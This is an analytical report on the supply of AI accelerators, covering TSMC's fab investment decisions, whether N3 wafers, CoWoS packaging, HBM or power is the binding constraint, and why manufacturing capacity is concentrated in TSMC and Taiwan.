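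Fouquet's warning supports Patel's argument, but some of the demand ASML can't meet may never become orders. ASML adds up the forecasts of competing chipmakers, and they can't all win the sales they hope for.

ASML's plans have also changed since Patel made his forecast. In March, the SemiWiki reader wondered whether ASML could ship 100 EUV machines a year by around 2030. The expansion ASML was considering in July would take it past that number in 2028. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers without new cleanroom space.

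Lithography could well become the binding constraint around 2028 or 2029, when many of the cleanrooms now under construction will be ready for machines. The 200-gigawatt figure is much less certain, because it depends on throughput, the number of exposures per wafer and the share of machines that goes to AI chips.

### What an idle fab costs

A fab takes years to build because of the physical work involved. TSMC's reasons for not starting more of them earlier were mostly financial.

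A fab incurs nearly all of its cost before it sells a wafer. Accountants spread this cost over the machines' useful life as depreciation, and the annual charge is the same whether the fab is full or empty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fab costs $20 billion, depreciates over five years and can make 30,000 wafers a month. It sells each wafer for $25,000 and spends $5,000 per wafer on materials, power and other costs that rise with output.

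At full capacity, the fab has revenue of $9 billion a year. After $1.8 billion in running costs and $4 billion in depreciation, it makes a profit of $3.2 billion. At half capacity, revenue and running costs fall by half but depreciation stays at $4 billion, so the fab loses $400 million. It has to be about 56 percent full to break even.

A slump does the most damage in a fab's first few years. If demand falls in the sixth year, the same fab can run at half capacity and still earn $3.6 billion, because it has no depreciation left to charge. But a foundry that expands during a boom may have many new fabs when the boom ends.

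The same numbers show why a foundry would build less capacity than its customers want. One wafer of annual capacity costs about $11,100 in depreciation, whether or not it is used. If a customer wants the wafer, the foundry earns $20,000 before depreciation. Adding that capacity therefore makes sense only if the chance of using it is more than 56 percent.

If a cloud company would make a further $60,000 by renting out the chips on that wafer, the wafer is worth $80,000 to the two companies together. The capacity is then worth adding if the chance of using it is at least 14 percent. When the chance is between 14 and 56 percent, the cloud company would like the foundry to build, but the foundry would be sensible to refuse. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one.

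Higher wafer prices would narrow this gap by giving the foundry more of the benefit, and so would contracts that make customers pay for unused capacity. But when asked in July about memory makers' much higher margins, Wei ruled out a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, saying TSMC's customers could not survive it.

New fabs also reduce profits while they ramp up, even when demand is strong. In July, TSMC expected the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. It expects overseas fabs to lower the margin by another three to four points in the coming years. TSMC can easily afford this, with a gross margin of 66.4 percent in the third quarter, but it worries that demand will fall after it has paid for the fabs.

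### "TSMC Risk" and TSMC's answer

Thompson's essay applies this logic to the AI boom. In late 2025, executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. Thompson traces the shortage to TSMC's capital spending, which jumped in 2021 and then stayed about flat, with small declines in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and the cloud companies were spending much more, but Thompson thinks TSMC didn't believe the hype, and he calls the company a brake on the AI buildout.

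Thompson considers this behavior rational. A foundry's costs are almost all capital costs, so it suffers more than most businesses if demand doesn't appear. But he argues that TSMC's caution only moves the risk to the cloud companies. If TSMC builds too little, the cloud companies miss out on revenue, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. This loss is harder to see than an empty fab because it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

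Thompson argues that asking TSMC to build more won't help, because it has already declined the risk of doing so. He thinks only the fear of losing business to a competitor would change its mind, so the cloud companies and chip designers should help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative, even though moving a chip to either is slow and risky.

The timing fits his account. A fab takes two to three years to build, so a decision in 2023 would have added capacity in 2025 or 2026, when N3 ran short. Chiam and colleagues also note that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

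But the right decision is easier to see now than it was in 2023. Until 2026, phones and PCs accounted for most of the demand for N3. To build enough N3 capacity, TSMC would have had to predict that all the main AI chip families would move to N3 at about the same time, and in what volumes. It probably had good information about the move, because Wei says TSMC knows its customers' product plans several years ahead, but the volumes were much harder to foresee.

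TSMC responds to doubts about its planning by saying that it investigates demand itself. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion and that a careless investment would be a disaster. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and their customers, mainly the cloud companies. They told him they had started arranging power five or six years earlier and that their bottleneck was TSMC's chips. He also looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment.

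In July, Wei explained why TSMC doesn't just add up its customers' forecasts. He believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." Each expects to do well against the others, so their combined forecasts are too high. TSMC was also checking the progress of data centers, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October, it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at U.S. data centers, and Wei said the results were good (张's transcript).

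These checks help guard against customers ordering more chips than they can install, but they are less useful for deciding how many fabs to build. A data center that is nearly finished in 2026 will need chips in 2026 or 2027, while a fab that TSMC starts now will supply chips from 2028 or 2029 and has to stay busy for years after that. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way.

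Thompson accepts that TSMC is careful. His main objection is that TSMC's calculation leaves out what its customers lose when it builds too little capacity. The checks don't resolve this, because better information about demand doesn't add those losses to the calculation.

Thompson expected TSMC's capital spending to rise by about 32 percent in 2026, from $41 billion in 2025, but the company's July plan implies an increase of 46 to 56 percent. Competition may have contributed, as Thompson would predict. Wei said in July that TSMC always considers its competitors when it plans capacity, and in October that it had no intention of leaving business to others. But he attributed the higher budget to growing demand, pressure from customers and rising equipment prices. Because equipment prices are rising, capacity will grow by less than spending.

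### What TSMC is building

TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July and kept it there in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). In July, TSMC said 70 to 80 percent of the budget, or between $42 billion and $51 billion, would go to advanced process technologies, about 10 percent to specialty technologies, and the remaining 10 to 20 percent to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei called the split approximate because TSMC moves money to whichever machines are holding up production.

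Most of the expansion that will help AI chips in the next two years is at N3. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its original target, so building new N3 fabs several years after the node's launch is a change of policy. TSMC planned three of these fabs in July and added a fourth, in Tainan, in October. The dates come from 张's transcript.

| N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Planned start of volume production |
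|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete, machines arriving | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

Since each fab needs time to ramp up, even the first will probably add little before the second half of 2027.

TSMC is also increasing N3 output at its existing fabs in Taiwan by converting equipment from N5, its 5 nm process, to N3. This avoids the wait for a new building, and because N5 already uses EUV, the scarcest machines are in place. The conversion reduces N5 capacity, which is still needed for older AI chips such as Blackwell. TSMC makes up for some of this loss by sharing work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines.

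Chiam and colleagues expected these efforts to push N3 utilization above 100 percent in the second half of 2026. Utilization can exceed 100 percent because a fab's official capacity is based on an assumed pace and amount of downtime, which its operators can improve on. TSMC can also send wafers to other fabs to have some of the layers made there.

Revenue figures suggest that converting N5 machines is working. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 33 percent in the third, while N5's fell from 33 to 28 percent. If wafer revenue again grew in line with the total, N3 revenue rose by about 28 percent before any of the four new fabs had opened, and N5 revenue stayed roughly flat. Higher prices or a different mix of products could explain part of the increase, so N3 wafer output may have grown less. These gains are also limited because TSMC can convert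 each N5 machine only once.

TSMC expects faster growth at N2, with annual capacity for the N2 family more than doubling in 2027. An analyst on the July call said TSMC had shown growth of around 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028 at its symposium earlier in 2026, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher. Some phone chips are moving from N3 to N2, which leaves more N3 wafers for AI.

張's transcript lists 13 planned leading-edge and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad, about as many as TSMC reported in May. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) puts the total at nearly 25, perhaps because it includes projects at an earlier stage.

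TSMC can still slow its expansion if demand weakens. In July, it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, but Wei refused to give a firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. Machines make up most of a fab's cost, so a company can build the shell early and order the machines later, when it knows more about demand.

That strategy works only if the machines are available when the company wants them. In July, Wendell Huang said TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, because it had planned with equipment suppliers well in advance. But Wei mentioned a shortage of testers on the same call. In October, Huang called equipment supply tight, but he again stressed the early planning and didn't cut the budget. A day earlier, Fouquet had warned that ASML could not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028.

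None of the dates for the N3 fabs had slipped by then, and TSMC had moved the Arizona fab's date slightly earlier. The equipment shortage is more likely to affect fabs that TSMC hasn't ordered machines for yet. Analysts on average expected TSMC's capital spending to reach about $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expected $90 billion. Given the two-to-three-year delay Wei described, most of that money would add wafers in 2029 or 2030, if suppliers can deliver the machines.

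## Which input has limited the number of AI chips?

A designer can make only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows. Over a given period, the number of chips is the smallest of these three amounts:

- logic wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

The formula leaves out the dies and memory stacks lost in failed packages, but these losses matter little at the 98 percent packaging yield that TSMC reports.

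To compare the three amounts, suppose that Nvidia's Rubin had received all the N3 wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM available for AI in 2026.

| Input | Supply in 2026 | Conversion | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 650,000 N3 wafers | 65 dies × 70% good ÷ 2 per GPU | 14.8 million |
| Packaging | 1.2 million CoWoS wafers | 10 packages × 98% good | 11.8 million |
| Memory | 120 million HBM stacks | ÷ 8 per GPU | 15 million |

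The logic supply is based on estimates by Chiam and colleagues, which imply that TSMC makes at least 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026 and that just under 60 percent of them go to AI. The 70 percent yield is an assumption. The simple defect model gives 45 percent for a die this large, but spare circuits make some of the defective dies usable.

The packaging supply figure uses average capacity over the year. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a TechNews report, puts it at 130,000 at the end of 2026. The table assumes that Rubin's interposer measures 5.5 reticles, so ten fit on a wafer.

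According to Chiam and colleagues, 27.7 billion gigabits is nearly 80 percent of demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, so total demand is about 35 billion gigabits, or 120 million of the 36 GB stacks used in Rubin. Actual supply may have been lower than demand.

With these values, packaging limits output, but only narrowly. If only 55 percent of the dies worked, logic would limit output to 11.6 million GPUs. If interposers were small enough for 13 to fit on a wafer, packaging would suffice for 15.3 million GPUs, and logic would again be the limit.

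Nvidia could not have made this many Rubins, because other chips use the same supplies. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to ship in higher volumes than Rubin in 2026. Blackwell needs packaging and memory but no N3 wafers, so including it would make packaging and memory look scarcer. But server processors and networking chips use some of the N3 wafers in the table. The estimates alone are too rough to identify the limit, so analysts have also looked for indirect evidence.

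### Epoch AI's study of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 percent of its logic wafers from the 3 to 5 nm nodes. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks.

To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch divided TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at these nodes, so Epoch scaled the result up to get a total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it took year-end capacity estimates from SemiWiki and TrendForce and assumed steady growth in between.

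Epoch then adjusted for production lags. With a 16-week lag, the logic wafers for chips shipped in 2025 date from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch approximated this period with a third of 2024's production and two-thirds of 2025's. It shifted packaging and memory by about eight weeks, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. Because supply was growing quickly, the same capacity estimates without the shift would give a higher figure for 2025, about 645,000 CoWoS wafers.

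To calculate demand, Epoch started with its own estimates of chip sales. It added the yearly change in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because the parts and unsold chips they hold have already used up some of the supply. It assumed that half of the unfinished chips were only logic dies and that the other half already had memory and packaging. It then converted chips into wafers and memory using estimates of die size, yield, packages per wafer and memory per chip.

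Many of these values are uncertain, so Epoch gave each uncertain value a triangular distribution, which is defined by a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. Epoch then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew one number from each distribution and recalculated the shares. It reports the median of the results and the range that contains 90 percent of them.

That range depends on the inputs being roughly right. Epoch inferred chip sales from revenue, which is difficult when a company sells two generations at once, and neither TSMC nor the designers publish the yields. Epoch also left out inventories at Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimated what they used. The simulation drew each value independently, so it understates the uncertainty if several errors have a common cause, such as analysts relying on the same supply-chain contacts.

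TSMC's accounts provide a rough check on the 12 percent. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said AI accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue. Advanced packaging accounted for slightly over 10 percent of revenue, and N3 and N5 together for 60 percent of wafer revenue. Assuming accelerators made up 18 percent of revenue, their dies would account for about 14 percent of N3 and N5 revenue if accelerators brought in all the packaging revenue, and about a third if the 18 percent included no packaging.

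Epoch's 12 percent therefore looks a little low, although TSMC's figure may include chips from designers other than the four. Even a share of one third would be far below the shares for packaging and memory.

### What a high share can show

Accelerator designers are almost the only large buyers of HBM, so they would account for most sales even if half of the memory makers' production lines were idle. Because Epoch measured HBM supply by market value, its 90 percent figure mainly reflects who buys HBM and is weak evidence of whether more was available.

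The CoWoS figure is better evidence because Epoch compared use with capacity. If half the lines had been idle, the share would have been much lower. But the capacity figures are analysts' estimates, and analysts may have derived some of them from chip sales, which would make use and capacity match almost automatically. Full packaging lines also don't prove that packaging was the limit, since TSMC may have built just enough lines for the dies it expected to make.

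AI chips used a low share of advanced logic wafers, but fabs did not necessarily have spare ones, since phone and PC makers used many of the rest. AI companies therefore had other customers to outbid for wafers. If they used 12 percent of advanced wafers, taking a tenth of everyone else's would have increased their supply by 73 percent. They had no comparable group of other customers to displace in packaging.

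In practice, designers can't take over wafers that quickly, because phone makers place orders well in advance and a fab line for one node can't immediately switch to making chips for another. At the time, TSMC described AI-related capacity as very tight in both the front end and the back end, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). So some designers may have been short of wafers too.

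Still, packaging was probably the most common limit between 2023 and 2025. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) dates the shortage of CoWoS packaging to 2023. Chiam and colleagues dispute that packaging was still the main problem in 2026, but they also list it among the earlier constraints.

### CoWoS capacity since 2023

TSMC has increased CoWoS capacity very quickly, according to analysts and press reports. The growth column uses the middle of each range.

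| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times | Epoch AI |
| 2026 (expected) | 130,000 | 1.9 times | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 (expected) | at least 200,000 | 1.5 times | Chen |
| 2028 (expected) | 260,000 | 1.3 times | AsiaAI.FYI |

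The later figures are less reliable. Chen attributes the 200,000 figure to "market chatter" and doesn't tie it to the end of the year. But TrendForce forecasts a similar level. It expects TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027, which would mean more than 208,000 wafers a month if capacity starts at 130,000.

By these estimates, capacity will have grown about ninefold in the three years to the end of 2026. The number of packages has grown more slowly because packages have become larger. If every customer used 3.3-reticle interposers at the end of 2025 and 5.5-reticle ones at the end of 2026, monthly output would rise only from about 1.2 million packages to 1.3 million, even with wafer capacity nearly doubling. Customers use a mix of sizes, but the example helps explain how buyers could be left short despite rapid expansion.

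### The case for N3 wafers as the limit

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam et al., March 2026) argues that the main shortage had moved from packaging to the front end, above all to N3, because the main AI chip families had all moved to N3 at about the same time. Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 used N3, and AMD planned to keep it for parts of its next accelerator.

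Other chips in the same data centers have also moved to N3. The Vera central processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks uses N3 for all its silicon, and new network switches and optical components also need 3 nm wafers. One estimate is that AI products of all kinds take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027.

At these shares, AI companies have much less room to grow at other customers' expense. With 60 percent of the wafers, they could increase their supply by at most two-thirds, even if every phone and PC maker left N3. With 86 percent, they could increase it by at most 16 percent. After that, they would need TSMC to make more N3 wafers, and new fabs take two to three years.

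Chiam and colleagues expected packaging capacity to stay tight but become less of a problem. TSMC could send some of the work to packaging contractors, and Amazon and Google were starting to adopt Intel's EMIB for some of their chips. They also note that TSMC plans CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without dies would waste money.

If TSMC plans well, wafers and packaging run out at about the same time, which makes it harder to say which one is the limit. Increasing only one would then hardly raise output, and customers could truthfully complain of a shortage of either.

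### How many GPUs could phone wafers supply?

Chiam and colleagues estimate how many more AI chips could be made if some N3 wafers went to AI instead of phones. Moving 5 percent of the 437,000 wafers that phones use in 2026, or about 22,000 wafers, would be enough for about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 25 percent would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

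The smaller scenario implies 4.6 Rubins per wafer and the larger one 6.4. Rounding can explain the difference, because a figure of about 0.1 million could be anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000. The larger scenario is more precise, implying between 5.9 and 6.9 Rubins per wafer.

The die size suggests that a wafer supplies far more than 6.4 GPUs. A wafer holds about 65 Rubin dies, enough for 32 GPUs at two dies each if every die works. It would supply about 23 GPUs at a 70 percent yield and about 15 at a 45 percent yield. It would supply only 6.4 if just 13 dies worked, a yield of 20 percent. That seems too low for a product entering mass production on a node that TSMC has run since 2023.

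The estimate may include the other N3 chips that go with each GPU, but these probably don't account for all the extra silicon. At a 70 percent yield, 6.4 GPUs per wafer leaves enough silicon for seven large dies per GPU, and the GPU itself uses only two. A Rubin rack has one Vera processor for every two GPUs, plus switches and networking chips, and each GPU's share of these is unlikely to need as much silicon as the other five dies.

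Timing could account for more of the gap. Wafers spend time in the fab and then take another 16 weeks to reach shipment, so those started after about May 2026 would become GPUs only in 2027. If Chiam and colleagues counted only GPUs that could ship in 2026, a little over 40 percent of the year's wafers would contribute, which would reduce 15 GPUs per wafer to about six. But the same correction should apply to TPUs, which they estimate at about 14 per wafer. The correction would fit both estimates only if a TPU used far less N3 silicon than a Rubin.

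No single explanation fits easily, so the estimate of 0.1 million is best read as cautious. Based on die size alone, 22,000 wafers would supply about 320,000 Rubins at a 45 percent yield and 500,000 at 70 percent.

Whether N3 is the limit depends on how many GPUs each wafer produces. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the 650,000 N3 wafers that AI uses in 2026 would be enough for only about 4 million Rubins, far fewer than CoWoS could package, so N3 would be the limit. At 23 GPUs per wafer, those wafers would supply more dies than the packaging lines could handle. The real number depends on yields that Nvidia and TSMC keep secret.

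Extra logic wafers would also quickly create a need for more of the other inputs, as Chiam and colleagues acknowledge. At a 70 percent yield, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply dies for about 2.5 million Rubins. Those would need 20 million HBM stacks and around 250,000 packaging wafers, which is two and a half months of average CoWoS capacity in 2026.

The authors thought phone makers might cut orders because rising memory prices were making phones more expensive. TSMC's revenue gives only modest support for this. Smartphone chips brought in about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue shares from the January call and 张's transcript of the October one. Wei said in January that TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to price. Some phone chips also moved to N2, which frees N3 wafers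 without reducing TSMC's phone business.

### Was packaging still holding up production?

In July 2026, by contrast, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. He was answering an analyst's question about competition from Intel's EMIB-T. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported the same exchange.

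He also welcomed Intel's packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That reason makes sense only if some customers could get more logic wafers but not enough packaging for the dies. If wafers were the only limit, extra packaging at Intel would take business from TSMC without increasing its wafer sales.

Wei had a reason to answer this way, since it made a competitor's progress sound like good news for TSMC. On the same call, an analyst asked about 3 nm and more advanced nodes and suggested that demand was 30 to 50 percent above supply. Wei declined to give a number but said there was "a very big gap" between supply and demand. He said the bottleneck was sometimes in the front end and sometimes in the back end.

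Customers' interest in EMIB-T also suggests that packaging was scarce. A designer with enough packaging but too few dies would lose about 8 percent of its output by switching from CoWoS, because EMIB-T's reported yield is lower. The switch makes more sense if the designer has dies that it can't get packaged. This is weak evidence, since cost, package size or a wish to manufacture in the United States could also persuade a customer to switch.

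The March and July accounts could both have been right at the time. TSMC was making more N3 wafers in its existing fabs during 2026, partly by converting N5 equipment. More wafers would have increased demand for packaging capacity a few months later, especially as packages grew larger.

In April, TrendForce forecast that the severe packaging shortage would begin to ease slightly by 2027, as TSMC expanded and other suppliers took on more work. It also described 3 nm capacity as scarce. AsiaAI.FYI is more pessimistic and expects CoWoS to remain a significant bottleneck through at least 2028. TrendForce's forecast is compatible with Wei's description in July, because a shortage can ease for some time before it ends.

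### Is memory the next limit?

Chiam and colleagues consider memory the next-biggest constraint. If designers obtained more logic wafers, they would soon need more HBM. Rubin has 50 percent more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia has reportedly since settled on a smaller Rubin Ultra package, which would presumably reduce that increase.

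HBM also needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and the ratio was expected to approach four with HBM4. Nvidia wanted each HBM4 data connection to run at about 11 gigabits per second, which memory makers found hard to achieve with good yields. Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung. Stacks too slow for Nvidia's Rubin may still suit other chips, so Nvidia can run short even when total world supply looks sufficient.

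Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, just as TSMC can give phone wafers to AI customers. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM would become available if sales of consumer devices fell. A 25 percent drop would release 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80 percent of HBM demand in 2026. Since HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, the same wafers would supply only about 20 to 27 percent of that demand. Their base case is a 10 to 15 percent drop in consumer sales. At 10 percent, the released wafers would cover 8 to 11 percent of HBM demand.

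There is still more room to reallocate wafers in memory than at N3. The cited figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of DRAM bits demanded in 2026. Because HBM needs more wafer area per bit, that is roughly a quarter of DRAM wafer capacity, compared with AI's share of almost 60 percent at N3.

The bigger obstacle is price. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its profit margins were close to those on contracted HBM, or higher. Memory makers therefore had little reason to convert more lines to HBM, and buyers would probably have to offer more in the 2027 contracts. Nvidia and the large cloud companies can afford to, because computing power is worth so much to them. HBM is thus a serious limit in the short run, but higher prices can relax it if memory makers have cleanroom space and can achieve the required speeds.

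### Could electric power be the real limit?

Power limits the number of accelerators that data centers can run, while the other inputs limit the number that factories can make. If power were scarcer than chips, finished accelerators would pile up in warehouses and chip designers would eventually order fewer.

Wei, however, reported in January that the cloud companies considered TSMC's chips, not electricity, their bottleneck. They had an interest in telling TSMC this, because they wanted it to build more fabs. TSMC has an interest in believing them, but it also stands to lose billions if the chips can't be used. Its later inspections of U.S. data centers are better evidence than the customers' assurances, although TSMC hasn't published the results.

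Chiam and colleagues found that on-demand GPU rental prices were still rising in March 2026, even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. They also contacted every specialized GPU cloud company they knew and found no small clusters available.

High rental prices alone don't show whether chips or power are short, because either shortage reduces the computing available to rent. But if power had been the tighter limit and new chips easy to get, operators would have had good reason to replace Hopper GPUs with newer ones that do more work with the same electricity. Continued demand for the old chips suggests that new ones were hard to get. This evidence is only suggestive, because contracts and differences in cooling also keep old GPUs in place.

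Power can still delay particular projects. One company may have GPUs it can't run because its grid connection is late, while another has an empty building and no GPUs. Chiam and colleagues treat power as one of the constraints that have changed over time, and it could become the main one again if chip production catches up.

### What would identify the binding input?

The best evidence would come from stocks of parts at each stage of production. A shortage of one input leaves the others waiting.

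| Binding input | What would accumulate or stand idle |
|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Idle packaging lines and unused HBM |
| Packaging | Finished logic dies and unused HBM |
| HBM | Finished logic dies and idle packaging lines |
| Electric power | Finished accelerators in storage |

Companies rarely publish enough detail to show which input has limited the number of AI chips. TSMC's total inventory rose from 74 days at the end of 2025 to 87 in mid-2026, then fell to 82 in the third quarter, a decline TSMC attributed to higher wafer shipments. Dies waiting for packaging would raise the figure, but so would unfinished wafers as TSMC increases N2 production.

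Prices can also help identify the limiting input, because buyers will pay most for the input that would let them make more chips. In late October, 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成* (2026) reported that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent and that packaging lead times had grown. But TSMC says it sets prices strategically and doesn't take full advantage of shortages. Memory prices have risen much more, partly because memory makers approach pricing differently, so comparing price increases can't show whether TSMC's wafers or HBM are scarcer.

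The clearest test would be to increase one input and see whether accelerator production rises. If Intel and the packaging contractors add capacity and TSMC then sells more AI wafers, packaging was limiting production. If the new lines mostly take work from CoWoS and leave some CoWoS capacity idle, wafers or memory were the limit. Because of production lags, any effect on shipments should appear after about two months for extra packaging and about four months for extra logic dies.

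The limiting input can also vary by company, since a shortage that stops production at one chip designer may not affect another. TrendForce reports that Nvidia noticed the shortages early and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and substrates in advance, while Google secured some components too late and couldn't grow as fast as it wanted.

In late 2026, both N3 wafers and CoWoS are scarce. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) found shortages of all three in September, although TSMC had sounded more hopeful about packaging in August. In October, Wei said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and Wei couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

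The evidence doesn't show that either N3 or CoWoS is the sole limit. HBM is probably almost as limiting, and power seems to constrain individual sites more than the industry as a whole. The estimates for 2027 don't clearly show that this will change. If AI's share of N3 rises from 60 to 86 percent, AI companies will get 43 percent more N3 wafers even if total output stays the same. If total output also rises by 12 percent, they will get 60 percent more, which is about the growth TrendForce expects for CoWoS.

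The N3 shortage is nevertheless harder to relieve than the packaging shortage. Contractors and Intel can take over some packaging within months or a few years, while a designer that needs more N3 wafers has to wait for TSMC's new fabs or redesign its chip for another foundry.

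## Why is the capacity concentrated in TSMC and in Taiwan?

TSMC and Taiwan both dominate the manufacture of AI chips, but their shares can change separately. Taiwan's share falls when TSMC opens a fab in Arizona, but TSMC's doesn't, while both fall when a customer moves an order from Taiwan to Samsung's fabs in South Korea.

### How large the shares are

TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures that Focus Taiwan reported. Samsung came second with 5.9 percent. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73 percent. These figures include cheap chips that many foundries can make on old nodes, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips.

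Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at the 3 to 5 nm nodes. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, and TSMC's first Arizona fab has since started making 4 nm-class chips.

Apple says the Arizona fab is producing more than 100 million chips for it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each chip measured 100 mm², a wafer would supply roughly 600 chips. Apple would then need about 170,000 wafers, or around 5 percent of Epoch's estimate of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. That would put Taiwan's share of wafers at these nodes at about 85 percent, or slightly less after counting the wafers made in Arizona for Nvidia and AMD.

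However, all of TSMC's volume production at N3 and N2 will remain in Taiwan until its second Arizona fab opens in 2027. Every compute die in a Rubin GPU therefore comes from Taiwan.

Akimitsu uses a TrendForce estimate that TSMC has 90 percent of the market for CoWoS packaging. Taiwan's share is probably at least as high, because TSMC has yet to open a packaging plant in Arizona. ASE and SPIL, which take some of TSMC's overflow, also have their main plants in Taiwan.

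### What an index of 8,100 means

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A market split equally among ten companies has an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

Akimitsu's index for advanced packaging, with data as of July 2026, is 8,100. This is 0.9² × 10,000, so it rests entirely on the estimate of TSMC's share. Akimitsu leaves out the squares of the smaller companies' shares, which makes 8,100 a minimum, but including them would raise the index to 8,200 at most, if a single rival had the other 10 percent. An error in TSMC's share would matter more. A share of 80 percent would give an index of about 6,400 and 95 percent about 9,000, though both are still far above 1,800.

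The definition of the market is more debatable. CoWoS is TSMC's own method, so TSMC will have most of any market defined as CoWoS. Akimitsu argues that narrow markets are justified because a chip designer has no substitute for the step. That was roughly true in 2025, but Amazon and Google have started to adopt Intel's EMIB for some chips, and TSMC would have a smaller share of a market that included EMIB.

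The index also ignores geography. It would still be 8,100 if TSMC had spread its packaging lines over five continents.

### Why customers stay with TSMC

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips. At the time, most chip companies manufactured their own designs and sold spare factory time to others. TSMC manufactured only chips that other companies designed, which is known as the pure-play foundry model.

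TSMC has no products of its own that could benefit from what it learns about its customers' chips. This matters because a customer has to show its foundry the complete design and discuss its product plans years ahead. Samsung and Intel both sell processors, and Intel's compete directly with AMD's and Nvidia's.

Thompson argues in Stratechery that customers also have a financial reason to stay with TSMC. A chip costs little compared with the system and the business that depend on it, so moving to another foundry might save a few dollars per chip but could delay or ruin a product. He thinks Intel's technology is at least roughly comparable to TSMC's, but that the risk of switching would make customers hesitate even if the transistors were equally good.

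High volume also improves yield, because engineers find the causes of defects by processing wafers and studying the failures. Suppose TSMC has 0.1 defects per square centimeter and a rival has 0.2. In the simple yield model, 45 percent of TSMC's 8 cm² dies would work, compared with 20 percent of the rival's. TSMC would get 29 good dies from each wafer and the rival would get 13, so the rival would have to charge less than half of TSMC's wafer price to match its price per good die.

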